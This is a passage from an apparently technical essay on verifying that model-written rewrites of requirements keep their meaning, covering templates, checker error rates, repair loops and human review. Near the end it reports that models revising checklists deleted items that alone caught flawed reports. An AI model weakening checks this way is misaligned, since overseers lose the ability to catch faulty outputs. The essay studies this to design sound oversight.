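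Agreement between several models is not enough either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five models from three companies as judges and had one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the grading criteria the judges disagreed on most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and everyday dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's preset criteria. With R1, judges might similarly agree more readily on "every dose needs a warning" than on a rule with an exception, so dropping the exception could look like an improvement.

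### Filling a template from the record

A program can build the hypothesis from the requirement record without any free rewriting. For a mandatory rule with a condition and an exception, the template could be:

"For every [item] in the transcript, if [condition] and it is not the case that [exception], then [action]."

With R1's entries, this gives "For every answer in the transcript, if the answer gives a medication dose and it is not the case that the user has opted out, then the answer includes a safety warning." When part of the record is "none stated", the program uses a template without that part. It also copies the modal strength into the separate tag. Someone has to enter the action as a statement ("the answer includes a safety warning"), not an instruction, and nested exceptions need their own template.

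The best evidence for this approach comes from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which translated 112 aerospace requirements into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events follow one another. When GPT-4o wrote the formulas directly, two experts accepted 43.8% of them. The model had found 98.5% of the basic statements that the formulas needed, so most of the errors were in how it combined them. When GPT-4o instead filled in a structured tree in stages and fixed rules wrote the formula, the experts accepted 88.4%. They accepted 65.2% when the tree was left out, and 58.9% when the tree was used but not built in stages. It may therefore be better to have a model fill in a requirement record one field at a time.

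Other projects provide some support. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports better accuracy when requirements are rewritten in a restricted form of English before being converted to formulas, and cites other work that found gains of 18–43%.

Fixed rules can also repeat a mistake in every rewrite. One aerospace requirement sets an angle to a weighted average from two navigation modules "unless" the system switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula by Ma and colleagues translates "unless" as "until". In standard temporal logic, "A until B" also requires B to happen eventually, so a system that ran on both modules forever would violate the formula, though the English sentence doesn't seem to forbid this. A template that treated R1's "unless" the same way would require every user who receives a dose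 to opt out eventually.

Templates move the risk of drift from the hypothesis to the record, where a mistake is easier to spot. They also produce clumsy sentences that an NLI model trained on everyday descriptions may misjudge, so it makes sense to test each template on a few transcripts with known verdicts.

### Keeping the requirement beside the hypothesis

If the checker is a general language model, its prompt can include the original requirement along with the hypothesis. *PReMISE* (2026) gives an example of how a judge can fail without the source text. Suppose a policy requires customers to return electronics within 30 days. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" might give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period. A judge with the policy in its prompt could detect the conflict.

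The prompt has to specify which text takes priority. Otherwise, if the hypothesis has lost R1's exception, one judge may follow the hypothesis and another R1. Even if the requirement takes priority, a faulty hypothesis can go unnoticed because the verdict is correct, and the hypothesis then causes errors when someone reuses it with an ordinary NLI model.

Running the check once with the hypothesis alone and once with the requirement alone is more informative. If the verdicts differ, a person should look at the rewrite. The comparison can reveal only drift that affects the outputs tested, and nobody appears to have measured how often it works.

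### What a checker lets through

Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 requirements and 10% of the rewrites have drifted. The checker catches 90% of the drifted rewrites and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Faithful | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the flags are correct, and the share of drifted rewrites falls from 10% of the whole collection to 1.2% of those accepted. If a review takes five minutes, checking the 135 flagged rewrites takes about 11 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. (For comparison, Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator takes five to eight minutes to extract a rule by hand.)

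Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the loss a drifted hypothesis would cause. Let p be the probability that a rewrite has drifted, c the time needed to review it, and L the time lost by using it if it has drifted. If reviewers catch all drift, a review is worthwhile when pL > c, or p > c/L. Suppose a review takes five minutes and a drifted hypothesis for R2, the recommendation to cite sources, wastes two hours. The threshold is then 5/120, or 4.2%, so the practitioner can accept the checker's approval. If a drifted hypothesis for R1 wastes 20 hours of investigation, the threshold is 5/1,200, or 0.4%, so a person should review it even if the checker approves it. Counting harm to users would lower that threshold further.

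Repair loops can undermine these figures. Suppose every rewrite of the 100 difficult requirements contains a mistake, and the checker has an independent 10% chance of missing it each time. With up to three repairs after the first attempt, the chance that a bad version passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the loop would accept about 34 drifted rewrites instead of 10. Real misses won't be fully independent, but the risk grows with each attempt. It is safer to allow one repair and then use a different checker or a person. A stricter prompt, such as Kaliutau's checklist, can lower the miss rate but doesn't remove this effect.

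### Errors that cancel in the average

Even a few drifted hypotheses can distort compliance figures in ways that an average hides. Suppose a practitioner tests two requirements on 1,000 outputs each, and 100 outputs violate each one. One hypothesis is weaker than its requirement and misses 40 violations. The other is stronger than its requirement and flags 45 compliant outputs.

| Hypothesis | True violations | Violations missed | Compliant outputs flagged | Reported violations |
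|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 (6%) |
| Strengthened | 100 | 0 | 45 | 145 (14.5%) |

The average reported rate is 10.25%, close to the true rate of 10%, even though 85 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong. The second requirement appears to have more than twice as many violations as the first, so a team might work on the wrong problem. An instruction that balances the direction of drift, like the one about certainty, could produce a similarly misleading average.

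If people label a sample of outputs for each requirement, the practitioner can correct the measured violation rates. The weakened hypothesis catches 60% of violations, so a measured rate of 6% means a true rate of 6% / 0.6, or 10%. The strengthened one wrongly flags 5% of compliant outputs, so a measured rate of 14.5% means a true rate of (14.5% − 5%) / 95%, also 10%. But the corrected rates don't show which verdicts were wrong. If the 40 missed violations were dangerous doses without a warning, someone still has to correct the hypothesis and test those outputs again.

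### When a person should decide

Whether to involve a person should depend on both the stakes and the type of drift. No study has tested a full set of rules for this, but the following is a reasonable starting point.

| Finding | Low stakes, such as R2 | High stakes, such as R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The tag for modal strength doesn't match the record | Restore it from the record | Restore it, and have a person confirm the record |
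| A quantifier, condition, exception or threshold has changed | Refill the template and check once more | Send it to an expert |
| The rewrite adds a demand | Remove the addition | Remove it, and ask the author whether the requirement should change |
| The requirement has several admissible readings | Apply the house convention | Ask the author |
| Two checkers disagree | Send it to a reviewer | Send it to an expert |
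| The checkers find no drift | Accept it, and review a random sample | Have an expert read it before use |

The random sample should be large enough to give a useful upper bound on the drift rate. A failed repair should go to a person even when the stakes are low.

Some requirements are worth checking more closely even if the rewrite passes. The round-trip study found 26 rules that no repair method could fix. Amrollahi and colleagues attribute these failures to exceptions, complicated combinations of "and" and "or", numerical limits that depend on another condition, and concepts missing from the formal vocabulary. The first three are visible in a requirement record, so a program can send such requirements to an expert before any model rewrites them.

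Reviewers need to see the requirement and the hypothesis side by side, with the differences highlighted, and be asked whether the meaning has changed. In a blind comparison by Inthongsuk and colleagues, ten practitioners ranked the quality of requirements and two models' rewrites of them, and put the original first in only one of 100 rankings. Reviewers who are asked which version is better will therefore probably choose the rewrite, whether or not it has drifted.

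Differences between a requirement and its rewrite are easier to judge with a concrete case. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for three short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. Running this prompt in both directions on a requirement and its rewrite would give a reviewer possible examples of false passes and false failures, though the two may still differ if the model finds none. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had models explain which phrase of a requirement corresponded to which part of the formula, to help people without training in logic. If a model mapped a requirement to a hypothesis in the same way, a dropped exception would have no counterpart in the hypothesis.

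Authors can help by marking words that must not change. One participant in the study by Mircea and colleagues complained that the model had replaced words that were meant to stay. For R1, the protected words might be "every", "safety warning" and "opted out", and a program could flag any rewrite that lacks one of them.

Once a person has approved a hypothesis, no model should be able to change it without a new approval. In revision experiments by Asgari and colleagues, models deleted 186 checklist items. Of these, 78 had each been the only item to catch some flawed report, while only two had contributed to failing a correct one. The approval should apply to a specific version of the requirement, so that if someone edits R1's exception, the old hypothesis goes back for review.
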